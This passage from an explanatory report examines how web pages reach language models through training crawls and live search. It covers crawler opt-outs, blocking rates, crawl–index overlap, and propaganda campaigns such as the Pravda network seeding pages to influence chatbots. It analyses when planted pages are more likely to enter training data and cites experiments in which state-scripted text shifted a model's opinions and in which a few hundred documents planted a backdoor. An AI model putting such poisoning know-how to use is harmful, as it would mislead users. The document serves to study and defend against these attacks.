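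The link is likely to be weakest for obscure subjects. In the construction-software market, the model behind ChatGPT named the vendors that Chen and Koudas tracked for only 2–16% of the questions. It included brand names in 3% of its search queries and instead took vendors' names from its first results. The odds that an answer named a vendor were 39.7 times higher if it cited an outside page that named the vendor, compared with 4.2 times higher in the home-internet market. The bathhouse is more like a small software vendor than a national internet provider, so a model that has little information about it will mostly repeat what the search returns.

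### Crawlers for training, for search and for both

Whether a page can be used in both training and live search depends partly on which crawlers its owner allows. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, use separately named crawlers for the two purposes, while Google and Microsoft do not.

| Operator | Crawler for training | Crawler for search | How an owner can refuse training and stay in search |
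|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | Block GPTBot |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Block ClaudeBot |
| Google | Google's ordinary crawlers, including Googlebot | The same crawlers | Disallow the name Google-Extended |
| Microsoft | Bingbot | Bingbot | NoArchive or NoCache tags until early 2027, then a shared signal |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | None | Block CCBot |

OpenAI's separately named crawlers may share the results of one crawl. OpenAI and Anthropic also each have a program that opens a page when a user's question calls for it. Anthropic lets site owners block its program, Claude-User. OpenAI says that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit. Until December 2025, OpenAI's documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that site owners could control through robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises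 ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

In *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026), Common Crawl advises website marketers to let its crawler, CCBot, access their sites, arguing that a model never learns about a site the crawler can't reach.

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt entry that lets a site owner refuse AI training by all four companies. Microsoft will honour the entry from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to do so early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have set no date for completing the change (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). The entry states a preference about how a page is used but does not stop a crawler from fetching it. At Google, the entry will also keep a site's text out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages, so it blocks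 some use in live search as well as training.

Shared crawling may become more common as a result. *AIPREF update*, a post about the standards work behind such signals, describes the advantage of letting a company fetch a page once and have each of its products check whether the owner permits that product's use of the page. If the owner has expressed no preference, a single fetch would supply both training and search.

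### Whether pages crawled for Google Search train its models

According to Google's documentation, Google may train Gemini on pages gathered by its search crawlers unless the site owner opts out with a Google-Extended entry in robots.txt. Google has no separate crawler by that name. Its ordinary crawlers fetch the page either way, and the entry only controls how Google may use the text afterwards.

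This partly answers a complaint from the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote that owners can't refuse training by Google without leaving its search results. They can refuse it for Gemini and stay in the results, but it has been less clear whether they can for the AI features inside Google Search. In May 2025, in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search, Google DeepMind vice-president Eli Collins testified that Google's search division could train its AI on pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. According to Briefly's *Google Had Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI*, Google had also considered separate opt-outs for indexing, training and display, but decided against giving publishers that much choice.

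Google has since changed some of this. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that in June 2026 the UK's competition regulator imposed a binding requirement on the company, and Google began testing a new setting. Google's help page *Search generative AI control* explains that the setting keeps a site out of the AI answers in Google Search without affecting its ordinary ranking. The setting does not affect training. Owners who want to "limit" the training of the models behind those answers can use Google-Extended, which has a wider role than Collins's testimony implied. Google may still use excluded sites' pages to help its search systems understand language.

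Neither the testimony nor the help pages identify which pages trained a particular model.

Some site owners now drop out of both search and training because the same crawler collects pages for both. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, announced that from 15 September 2026 it would treat Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's crawler as combined search and training crawlers. Customers who have chosen to block training will therefore block these crawlers too, according to the Cloudflare passage that Willison quotes. A newspaper that only wanted to keep its articles out of training could also disappear from Google's results.

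### How many sites block each crawler

Most sites block no AI crawler by name. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the robots.txt files of the million most-visited websites in September 2025. A year later, the web-scraping company Zyte (2026) checked 11,100 sites for its *State of Web Access 2026*. The table gives the share of sites that blocked each crawler.

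| Crawler or setting | Main use | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Zyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| CCBot | Public archive | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Google-Extended | Training and Gemini answers | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| ChatGPT-User | Users' requests | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| PerplexityBot | Search | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| OAI-SearchBot | Search | no figure | 2.9% |
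| Googlebot | Search and training | 4.0% | no figure |

The two columns do not show a fall in blocking, because Zyte looked at different sites and counted only rules that name the crawler. Another 27.2% of sites in its sample had a general rule against all bots. In both surveys, owners blocked training more often than search. At least 5.5% of the sites in Zyte's sample blocked GPTBot by name but not OAI-SearchBot, which leaves their pages open to ChatGPT's search and closed to OpenAI's training crawler.

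If a site blocks GPTBot but not CCBot, OpenAI can still get its pages for training through Common Crawl. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Paul Bannister of the advertising company Raptive called the new shared signal "window dressing" for this reason. The four companies have not promised to avoid Common Crawl or text bought from other scrapers.

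Blocking search crawlers doesn't reliably keep a site out of answers either. Chen and Koudas found that 7.1% of the pages ChatGPT cited were on sites that disallowed OAI-SearchBot, and 19.9% of the pages Gemini cited were on sites that disallowed Googlebot. They read the robots.txt files after collecting the answers, so some owners may have added the block between the two steps. The companies may also have got some of the text from other suppliers.

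### Whether planted pages are more likely to take both routes

Reputable sites often block training crawlers, while someone who plants a page has every reason to allow them. Planted pages therefore seem more likely than other pages to be in both the training data and the search index. Agreement between what a model learned in training and what it finds by searching would then be least trustworthy where someone has tried to deceive the model.

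Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found the gap between reputable and unreliable news sites. In their data, 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. Outlets in every group blocked ChatGPT-User less often than GPTBot.

But permission is only part of what puts a page in the training data. Let $b$ be the share of ordinary pages whose owners refuse training, and let $t$ be the chance that an ordinary page ends up in the training data if its owner allows it. Let $t_p$ be the same chance for a planted page, whose owner always allows it. Among pages that a search engine can find, planted ones are in the training data more often only if

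$$t_p > (1-b)\,t$$

For GPTBot and the million most-visited sites, $b$ is about 0.106. If crawlers and filters treated both kinds of page alike, a planted page would be in the training data 1.12 times as often as an ordinary one. That advantage would disappear if the planted page's chance fell by more than 10.6%. Compared with pages from highly rated news outlets, where $b$ is 0.554, a planted page would be there 2.24 times as often, and its chance could fall by more than half before the advantage was gone. (This treats the share of sites as if it were the share of pages, and assumes that blocking is no more or less common among pages that search engines can find.)

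A planted page's chance may well be lower. A new site has few links, and Common Crawl visits such sites less. Someone who plants claims in comment sections also can't control the site's robots.txt, and if a newspaper blocks GPTBot, the block also covers the comments under its articles. But a determined planter can build links between sites or publish the same claim on hundreds of them, as the operators of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network do while allowing crawlers.

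The argument is also weaker for older subjects, because most blocks date from after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that site owners could refuse GPTBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training collection of educational text from Common Crawl. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Developers who use the older snapshots can still train on that text. Some newspapers have also made agreements with one company while blocking others. *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, have done this with OpenAI, so its models can draw on their articles through both training and live search.

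The argument is therefore strongest for a recent false claim on the planter's own site, when the pages contradicting it come mainly from newspapers that block training. Against the average web page, the planter's advantage is at most about 12% unless crawlers or filters favour the planted page for some other reason. This advantage hardly matters for the Ellsmoor bathhouse, because the hotel and the town council probably both have ordinary websites with no rules about AI, and crawlers may collect the right date as easily as the wrong one.

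### How fast each route changes and what can be undone

Changes a site owner makes take effect in search within days. OpenAI's search takes about 24 hours to adjust to a change in a site's robots.txt file. Google generally removes a site from its AI answers one or two days after the owner's setting to exclude it takes effect, although copies stored elsewhere in Google's systems can take longer to clear. An owner can also remove a page from Google Search completely by adding a noindex instruction.

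New pages can also affect answers quickly. Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, collected about two million citations in answers to questions about business software. Both work for Discovered Labs, which measures how often AI systems cite its clients. Among citations with a usable publication date, the median age of the content was 5.1 months for Claude and 8.0 months for ChatGPT. If a model's training cutoff is more than eight months old, at least half of the dated pages in such answers are probably too new for the model to have learned from, unless the dates only mark updates to older pages.

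A page can lose its influence on search just as fast. Chen and Koudas divided their collection into two-week periods and compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website. After two weeks, 40% of the variation between pages was still the same, and after ten weeks only 14% was. So a planted page that ChatGPT cites in July may no longer appear in its answers by September, even if nobody removes it.

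A page takes much longer to affect a model through training, because a developer must first collect the page, train a model on it and release that model. Once the model has learned from the page, the owner can't withdraw it. Anthropic says that blocking ClaudeBot signals that a site's "future materials" should stay out of its training data. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* warns owners not to treat a block as a deletion, because "content already in training sets stays there".

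A search company can remove a page from its index because the index stores each page under its address. A model has no separate entry for a page, since training spreads what it learns across weights that also hold everything else. The developer can leave the page out of the next model's training data, or train the current model further to stop it repeating the page's claim. That training may suppress the claim in answers to the questions the developer tests but not in answers to others. Meanwhile, people continue to use the old model, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep it indefinitely.

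The difference matters most when someone corrects a mistake. If the hotel's owner changes 1787 to 1887, the search index will have the new date after the crawler's next visit, but the model's weights will still hold the old one. A system that compares the two sources, which used to agree, will now find a conflict and may treat the corrected page as wrong. The model may also include 1787 in its next query and find a travel site that copied the date before the owner changed it.

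## How much crawls and search sources overlap

No published study measures how often the same information reaches both the memory and the search results of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers publish neither the pages they train on nor the index they search. Researchers have measured parts of this overlap using collections they can access. Their estimates of the share of a search engine's pages that are also in a public web archive range from 3% to 94%, mainly because the studies counted different things.

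### What to count

Suppose a developer's snapshot contains the Ellsmoor hotel's home page and a travel blog that copied a paragraph from the hotel's history page, but not the history page itself. A year later, a search tool returns the history page. Counting by site shows an overlap because the snapshot includes the hotel's site. Counting by page shows none because the snapshot lacks the history page's address. Counting by text shows an overlap because the blog contains the copied paragraph. If the blogger had reworded that paragraph, only counting by claim would show the overlap between the blog and the history page.

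Overlap in text and claims matters most for double counting, but nearly all the measurements count pages or sites because comparing addresses is much easier than comparing the claims on billions of pages.

The direction of the comparison matters too. Let $S$ be the set of pages that a search tool returns and $C$ the set of pages in a crawl. One can divide the number of shared pages by the size of either set:

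$$\text{share of search results in the crawl} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|S|}$$

$$\text{share of the crawl in the search results} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|C|}$$

If a search tool has returned 1,000 different pages and 370 of them are in a crawl of 2 billion, then 37% of the search results are in the crawl, but only about 0.00002% of the crawl is in the search results. A user who wonders whether the model had already met a retrieved page needs the 37%. Some researchers prefer one symmetric figure, the Jaccard similarity, which divides the shared pages by all the pages in either set:

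$$J = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|S \cup C|}$$

If two search engines each return ten pages and two of those pages are the same, each engine shares 20% of its results with the other, but their Jaccard similarity is 11% (2 shared pages out of 18 distinct pages).

A plain count gives every page or site equal weight, but search tools return some often and most rarely. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search products, found that 25 domains received 29.9% of ChatGPT's citations, and that ChatGPT cited 82.8% of its domains only once or twice. A crawl that held only those 25 domains would cover almost 30% of the citations but only a tiny fraction of the domains.

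The overlap also depends on the date, because a search index changes daily while a crawl snapshot stays fixed, and on whether a developer trains on one snapshot or dozens. Even when both include the same address, the text may differ because the site's owner may have changed the page after the crawl.

### Estimating overlap through a search box

Researchers faced this problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to compare search engines whose companies kept their indexes secret. In 1998 Bharat and Broder, in *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap*, showed how to compare them using only their public search boxes. Their method requires picking random pages from each collection and checking whether the other has them.

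Applied to a crawl $C$ and a search index $I$, it works as follows. Suppose 40% of the pages sampled from the index are in the crawl, and 10% of the pages sampled from the crawl are in the index. Both percentages describe the same shared pages, so

$$0.4\,|I| = 0.1\,|C| \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|C|}{|I|} = \frac{0.4}{0.1} = 4$$

The shared pages make up 40% of the index and 10% of the crawl, so the crawl is four times the size of the index. These percentages don't determine how large either one is. If they share 40 million pages, for example, the index has 100 million and the crawl 400 million.

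Bharat and Broder picked a page from a search engine by sending it a query of random words and choosing one of the first 100 results at random. The words came from a list of about 400,000 they had gathered from pages in Yahoo's directory. To check whether another engine had the page, they searched that engine for about eight of the page's rarest words and looked for the same address in the results.

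Samples chosen this way are not quite random. Long pages match more queries, so they turn up too often, and pages that an engine ranks low never reach the first 100 results. About 10% of the sampled pages had changing content and another 10% had too few distinctive words to check, which left 80% of the tests usable. The indexes also changed while the experiment ran, and an engine could in theory have hidden pages that its rivals had.

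Bharat and Broder worked for the company that ran AltaVista and could also draw pages directly from its index. In preliminary tests with those pages, they found less overlap than with the query method. They had expected this, because queries favour content-rich pages, which several engines tend to have. The query method therefore overstates the overlap between complete indexes. This matters less for studying language models, because a search tool also favours pages that rank well and match a query.

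The size ratio holds for any two collections, regardless of how their owners chose the pages. Bharat and Broder also estimated the size of the whole web, which requires the stronger assumption that the engines chose their pages independently. AltaVista had about half of the pages they sampled from each rival, so they inferred that it had about half the web, and its 100 million pages then implied a web of at least 200 million. The Stanford NLP textbook chapter *Index size and estimation* calls the independence assumption "far from true". Crawlers reach well-linked pages more easily, so two crawled collections, such as a training crawl and a search index, resemble each other more than random samples would.

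In November 1997, only 1.4% of the combined pages indexed by the four engines in the study were in all four indexes. Gulli and Signorini (2005) repeated the measurement with Google, Yahoo, MSN and Ask in *The Indexable Web is More than 11.5 Billion Pages*. They found an overlap of 28.85%. Part of the increase may come from a better way of checking whether a page was indexed, since these engines let the researchers look up an address directly.

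Anyone can look up an address in Common Crawl, so a researcher can collect the pages that an AI search tool cites and check whether each one is there. Checking whether pages from Common Crawl are in the search tool's index is harder, because AI search tools offer no way to look up a given page in their index.

### One search engine against one snapshot

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from *ClueWeb22* (Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 10 billion pages drawn from a commercial search engine's index around February 2022. The paper doesn't name the engine, but its lead authors worked at Microsoft. The researchers sorted the engine's pages by how likely a searcher was to click on each one and be satisfied. They took 200 million pages from the most popular group, 1.8 billion from the next and 8 billion from a less visited group, and left out the many pages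 that hardly anyone visits.

They compared these pages with two Common Crawl snapshots. The table uses their counts for the July 2022 snapshot, which had 3.1 billion successfully downloaded pages. Each row includes the pages in the row above it.

| Pages from the search index | Share of these pages in the snapshot | Share of their domains in the snapshot | Share of the snapshot among these pages |
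|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular 200 million | 13.8% | 71% | 0.9% |
| Top 2 billion | 7.1% | 50% | 4.6% |
| All 10 billion | 4.4% | 42% | 14.3% |

For the most popular pages, the overlap is 71% when counted by domain and 13.8% when counted by page. Common Crawl visits most of the sites that searchers use but collects only some of their pages in any one month.

Popular pages were more likely to be in the snapshot, about as one would expect from the way crawlers follow links. The snapshot had 13.8% of the most popular pages but only 3.8% of the 8 billion least popular. If a search tool took 90% of its results from the most popular group and 10% from the least popular, about 12.8% of its results would be in the snapshot, nearly three times the plain average of 4.4%.

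The last column rises as the others fall simply because a larger collection can contain more of the snapshot's pages. That column doesn't measure how much of the snapshot was in the search engine's full index, which was far larger than the 10-billion-page sample.

The July snapshot contained 13.8% of the most popular pages, but the August snapshot contained only 10.0%. The August snapshot was about 16% smaller, which explains only part of the drop. Both snapshots were also taken several months after the search engine's pages were collected, so some addresses may have disappeared by then.

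These figures are the best available for search results in general, but they describe single snapshots from 2022. A developer who trained on many snapshots would have had more of the popular pages.

### One snapshot or all of them

The July and August 2022 snapshots had only 104 million pages in common, or 4% of August's pages, but they shared 81% of August's domains. Overwijk and colleagues conclude that each snapshot is a sparse sample from much the same part of the web.

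The overlap is quite different when a snapshot is compared with all earlier ones. *Privacy at Scale* (2020), which used Common Crawl to find privacy policies, reports that the May 2019 snapshot had 2.65 billion pages, of which 825 million had addresses that no earlier snapshot contained. About 69% of the addresses had therefore appeared before. The share for August 2026 was about two thirds.

Small overlaps add up when there are many snapshots. If each earlier snapshot independently held 4% of the new one's pages, 28 of them together would hold 68%. (Real snapshots aren't independent, and overlap falls with time, so this shows only that a low monthly figure and a high cumulative one can both be right.)

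The July and August crawls together must have held between 14% and 24% of the popular search pages in ClueWeb22. The share is 14% if every page found in August was also found in July, and 24% if none was. Nobody has published the figure for the whole archive.

The twice-yearly crawl of German academic sites that Paris and colleagues studied shows most clearly how fast pages drop out. They estimate that, outside a permanent core of 6%, each crawl caught 51% of the addresses within its reach and 62% of the addresses survived from one crawl to the next. From these values, their formula predicts that 36% of a crawl's addresses will appear in the next crawl six months later, 24% in the crawl after a year, and 13% in the crawl after two years. So a training crawl and a search index that are two years apart may share few exact addresses, even if the two crawlers visit the same sites.

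*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) introduced this way of inferring a crawler's coverage from repeated crawls. The paper measures coverage by address, not content, so a page counts as lost if it moves to a new address with the same text, and as surviving if its owner rewrites it without moving it.

Common Crawl also compares its monthly snapshots by content digest, a short code calculated from a page's contents. The overlaps it finds this way are even lower, about as small as the 1% error in its counts. But changing a single character produces a different digest, so a page whose footer gives today's date looks new in each snapshot. Exact matching therefore misses nearly identical pages from which a model would learn much the same thing.

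### Pages that no snapshot contains

In *Data Scout*, Garg, Zahid and colleagues (2026) checked pages against the whole of Common Crawl. They wanted more mathematical training text than the archive could supply, so they built a system to find it. A language model divided mathematics into 405 subtopics and wrote 4,816 search queries. Google's top 50 results for each query led to 21,937 websites. The researchers tested some of these sites, kept 1,146 that had enough good mathematics, and followed links within each site, up to 50,000 pages.

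They then looked up 1,000 of the collected addresses in Common Crawl's index:

| Result of the lookup | Share of the 1,000 pages |
|---|---|
| Page in at least one snapshot | 36.8% |
| Page missing, but its host in the archive | 59.9% |
| Host never in the archive | 3.3% |

63.2% of the pages were not in any Common Crawl snapshot, almost always because the crawler had visited the site but not reached that page. For example, the archive has 2.5 million addresses from Carnegie Mellon University's computer science site, but the researchers still found pages there that the archive lacks.

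These pages came from a later crawl of sites the researchers had found through Google, not from the search results themselves. Google returned about five usable results per site, while the crawl collected an average of about 8,300 pages from each chosen site, many of them far from any page Google had returned. Pages that rank high in search results tend to have more links, which also makes Common Crawl more likely to visit them. The archive therefore probably contains more than 36.8% of real search results, at least for mathematics.

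The selection of sites biases the figures in the other direction. Garg and colleagues removed paywalled sites, major news outlets and scholarly publishers before crawling, and their crawler obeyed robots.txt, so they left out many of the sites most likely to block Common Crawl. For questions about the news, more search results could be missing from the archive, and more of them could come from hosts that Common Crawl has never crawled. Common Crawl warns marketers that a page can rank high in search and still be absent from its archive, partly because security services and content delivery networks now block AI crawlers by default.

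Garg and colleagues also say that most of the search sources' content has never been used to pretrain a language model. Looking up addresses in Common Crawl can't establish this, because OpenAI and Google have their own crawlers, and the same theorem or lecture notes may be in Common Crawl under another address.

### Well-known and obscure subjects

The 94% figure comes from a study of real search results, though it used a different archive. In *How to Search the Internet Archive Without Indexing It*, Kanhabua, Kemkes and colleagues (2017) searched Bing for the titles of English Wikipedia articles and checked whether the Internet Archive had ever saved the pages Bing returned. They grouped the queries by how often people viewed the articles, with 1,000 articles in each group.

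For the most viewed articles, the Internet Archive had 94% of Bing's top ten results. The share fell to 77% for articles ranked around 200,000th by views, 59% around 1,000,000th and 48% around 2,000,000th. Kanhabua and colleagues think recent pages cause part of the decline, because Bing ranks them high and the archive takes longer to reach pages on less popular subjects.

These percentages don't apply to model training, because the Internet Archive had been saving pages since 1996 and aims to preserve the web, while Common Crawl takes a sample of it. But coverage probably declines with obscurity in both, since both depend on crawlers finding a page and returning to it. The decline may continue for subjects more obscure than those Kanhabua and colleagues tested, all of which had a Wikipedia article. The Ellsmoor bathhouse probably doesn't have one.

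So a retrieved page about a famous subject is more likely to have been in the training data than the hotel's page is. For such a subject, a single shared page matters less, since the model has usually trained on many other pages about it.

### How little search engines share with one another

Two search engines can index mostly the same pages and still show users quite different ones because they rank them differently. Gulli and Signorini found 28.85% of the combined pages in all four indexes. Around the same time, Spink and others compared the results that the same four engines displayed for 12,570 queries. According to the summary of their study in *A Comparison of Source Distribution and Result Overlap in Web Search Engines* (Yagci, Sünkler and colleagues, 2022), only 1.1% of first-page results came from all four engines, and 84.9% came from just one.

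Yagci and colleagues made a similar comparison in April 2022 using 3,537 popular queries. They counted domains, which should give a higher figure than counting pages. For the top ten results, Google and Bing had a Jaccard similarity of 28% in Germany and 25% in the United States. DuckDuckGo and MetaGer, which take at least some of their results from Bing, had a similarity to Bing of 63–70% in Germany and 64–65% in the United States.

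AI search products differ even more in the pages they cite. In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) put 15 questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity on 6 June 2026. The products cited 528 different pages, of which 96.4% were cited by only one product. When two products answered the same question, their citations had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.8%, and in 84.9% of the comparisons they had no page in common. Comparing domains instead of pages raised the average to 2.7%.

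Each product's citations also changed quickly, with an average turnover of 67% from one day to the next (a Jaccard similarity of 33%). Even so, a product's citations on consecutive days were about 42 times as similar as different products' citations on the same day.

Tannenbaum works for Aiso Boost, a company that monitors AI citations, and all 15 questions were about software for tracking visibility in AI search. Many similar pages compete to answer such questions, so the products can differ more than on a question that only a few pages can answer. The daily comparison covers only one pair of days and leaves out Google. A larger study by Grossman and others, which Tannenbaum cites, used 11,500 queries and found an average similarity below 20% between Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini. The gap between products is therefore probably real, but smaller for most questions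 than Tannenbaum found.

No single figure can describe how much "AI search" overlaps with a training crawl. ChatGPT mostly retrieves pages that are missing from Google's top results for the same queries, so the overlap measured for Google may be a poor guide to ChatGPT's. The overlap can also change from one day to the next, because the same question may return different pages.

Answers with different citations can still rely on the same original source, however. If ChatGPT cites the hotel's page and Copilot cites the travel blog, the Jaccard similarity of their citations is zero, but both ultimately got the date from the hotel's owner.

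### Systems that search their own training data

In some research systems, the overlap is complete by design. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) describes a free search service for testing AI systems that write long research reports. The service is designed to return the same results from one experiment to the next, which commercial search can't offer. One collection it searches is part of FineWeb, a widely used training collection made from Common Crawl. That part contains more than 180 million English documents from a snapshot taken in late 2024.

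If a model has trained on that part of FineWeb, every page it retrieves from there was in its training data. Both the URL and the text match, because the service returns the archived copy instead of the live page. The overlap is smaller for a model trained only on older snapshots. Measured by URL, it could be quite small, because successive snapshots share few pages.

Ning and colleagues found that report-writing systems did about as well with their search service as with commercial search. Searching text that a model may have been trained on evidently doesn't make its reports much worse.

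Singh and colleagues built one kind of search store from pages in the model's training data and another from pages outside it, so the overlap by page was 100% for the first and zero for the second. The overlap by claim was probably well above zero for both, because all the text came from the same web collection, DCLM, in which many pages repeat the same facts. So even a search system designed to have no overlap can return a claim that the model already learned from another page.

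### What is known about AI citations

No published study reports how many of the pages cited by ChatGPT, Gemini or any other closed model were in that model's training data. Chen and Koudas have about 39,000 addresses that AI search tools cited. Looking these up in Common Crawl, as Garg and colleagues did with their 1,000, would be an easy way to get a partial answer. The result would miss pages that the companies collected with their own crawlers or licensed from publishers, and it would include pages that their filters had removed.

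Chen and Koudas tried to download every cited page with a crawler that obeys robots.txt, and 63.2% of the addresses returned usable HTML. (Garg and colleagues' figure for missing pages is coincidentally the same.) Chen and Koudas's result shows roughly how many cited pages such a crawler could have collected at the time. It isn't a strict upper limit for training data, since a site may have allowed a training crawler earlier and blocked it later. A site may also block GPTBot or CCBot by name but allow an unknown research crawler.

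An archived page doesn't always contain text a model can learn from. Visokay and colleagues counted 194.9 billion page captures in Common Crawl's history, of which only 58% were successful downloads with at least 500 characters of extractable text.

### An illustration with copied claims

No direct measurement is available, but a rough calculation can illustrate how page-level and claim-level overlap differ. It combines figures from different studies, so the result is not an estimate for any real model.

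Suppose 37% of retrieved pages are in the crawl, as in *Data Scout*, and 5.5% of those survive filtering, the rate that Graf and colleagues measured for Dolma 3. The chance that a retrieved page reaches the training data is then

$$0.37 \times 0.055 \approx 0.02$$

or about 2%. On these figures, a user who sees the hotel's page in an answer could be fairly confident that the model had never trained on that page.

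Now suppose that 100 pages repeat the hotel's date, and that each has an independent 2% chance of reaching the training data. All of them stay out only if each one does, so the chance that at least one gets in is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Page-level overlap is still 2%, but there is an 87% chance that the claim is in the training data.

The result depends heavily on the 2% chance per page, which may be too low. English pages pass the filter at a rate closer to one in seven, which raises the chance per page to about 5%. Pages that a search tool retrieves may also be better written than the average crawled page and pass the quality filter more often. The table gives the chance that at least one copy gets in.

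| Copies of the claim | At 2% per page | At 5% per page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 35 | 51% | 83% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% |

Assuming that the copies are independent makes these chances too high. If the 100 copies are on five sites with 20 pages each, and a crawler or filter takes either all of a site's pages or none, there are only five independent chances. At 2% each, the probability that any copy gets in is about 10%, not 87%. Copies with identical wording also tend to pass or fail the same filters, and deduplication may remove all but one of them. The calculation is more accurate for a claim that independent bloggers reword on unrelated sites, or for a planted claim that its author varies on purpose.

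Even if the claim gets into the training data, the model may not learn it. If each page has a 2% chance of inclusion, only two of 100 copies would get in on average.

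## Known cases of planted and propaganda pages

Researchers have followed a few propaganda campaigns and hoaxes part of the way from a web page to a chatbot's answer. There are four steps to look for: a crawler archives the page, a model learns its text or claim, a search tool retrieves the page for a user's question, and the model repeats the claim in its answer. People often mistake evidence of one step for evidence of another. For example, when a chatbot links to a propaganda site, a search tool has retrieved a page, but the model may have learned nothing from that site in training.

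### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network ("pravda" is Russian for "truth") is a group of pro-Kremlin news sites that almost entirely republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, much of it machine-translated. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that the network has 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably trying to influence chatbots more than human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

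*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for pages from the Pravda network's English-language site. The whole archive had 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's operators provide a sitemap that helps crawlers find their articles, and they were still adding pages faster than Common Crawl archived them.

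DFRLab predicts that this material will "almost certainly" skew future models. So far the audit shows only that Common Crawl has archived it. Forty thousand pages are about 0.002% of the size of one monthly snapshot, and a developer's filters would probably remove most of them. If one in seven passed the filters, fewer than 6,000 would reach the training data. That is far more than the 250 documents that can plant a backdoor, but the number needed to give a model a particular belief is unknown.

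The researchers could not test whether a model had learned the Pravda articles. Chat training hides much of what a model has memorised, so they needed a large open model without it. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, but its training cutoff is December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

### What Llama could recite

Older propaganda was easier to test for in training data. The researchers gave Llama the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. One article, published by the Russian state broadcaster RT in January 2023, made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama completed it almost word for word. A model can't reproduce a whole article from one sentence alone, so Llama must have trained on the text, either from RT's page or from a copy elsewhere.

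A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may recite an article even if a chatbot built on the same weights would reject the article's claim when a user asks about it.

The 17 captures may have mattered more than the article's popularity with readers. Developers often remove duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page captured in several snapshots can appear in the training data several times. Li, Haider and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles from the FineWeb training collections, which are deduplicated only within snapshots (*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, 2026). Removing duplicates across all snapshots would have left 58 million. However, Meta runs its own deduplication and hasn't said how many copies of the RT article it kept.

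Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 from RRN, a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any RRN content. DFRLab infers that Llama did not take in the archived pages. However, a failed completion is weaker evidence than a successful one, because Llama may have trained on RRN's articles and learned some of their claims without memorising the wording.

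The audit also covered Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media on sites made to look like independent news outlets. These sites load their articles with JavaScript, so the archived pages that the researchers checked contained no article text, and Llama could not reproduce any. The sites' paid press releases did not depend on JavaScript. Llama nearly reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about an Iraq War documentary, and it gave the phone numbers of companies that had advertised through such releases. Press releases go out to many sites, so Llama may have learned these from pages outside Glassbridge.

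### State media in commercial models

There is evidence from China that commercial models have learned propaganda. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection that draws on Common Crawl. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked only those sites would have missed the rest.

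Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had learned this text by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of it. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

Another experiment tested how such text affects a model's opinions. The researchers trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model with little Chinese in its original data, on additional Chinese documents and then gave it ordinary English-language chat training. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. In Graf and colleagues' experiment with rival companies, chat training had removed most of the planted preference.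 The effect may have survived chat training here because Llama 2 was trained on the state articles at the end of its pretraining, with less later text to dilute them.

Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets' share of the state media pages in English crawls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC supplied the rest. With labels from 2022 instead of 2025, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The last jump happened mainly because independent outlets began to refuse crawlers. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but the share is much higher in some smaller languages, such as 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur.

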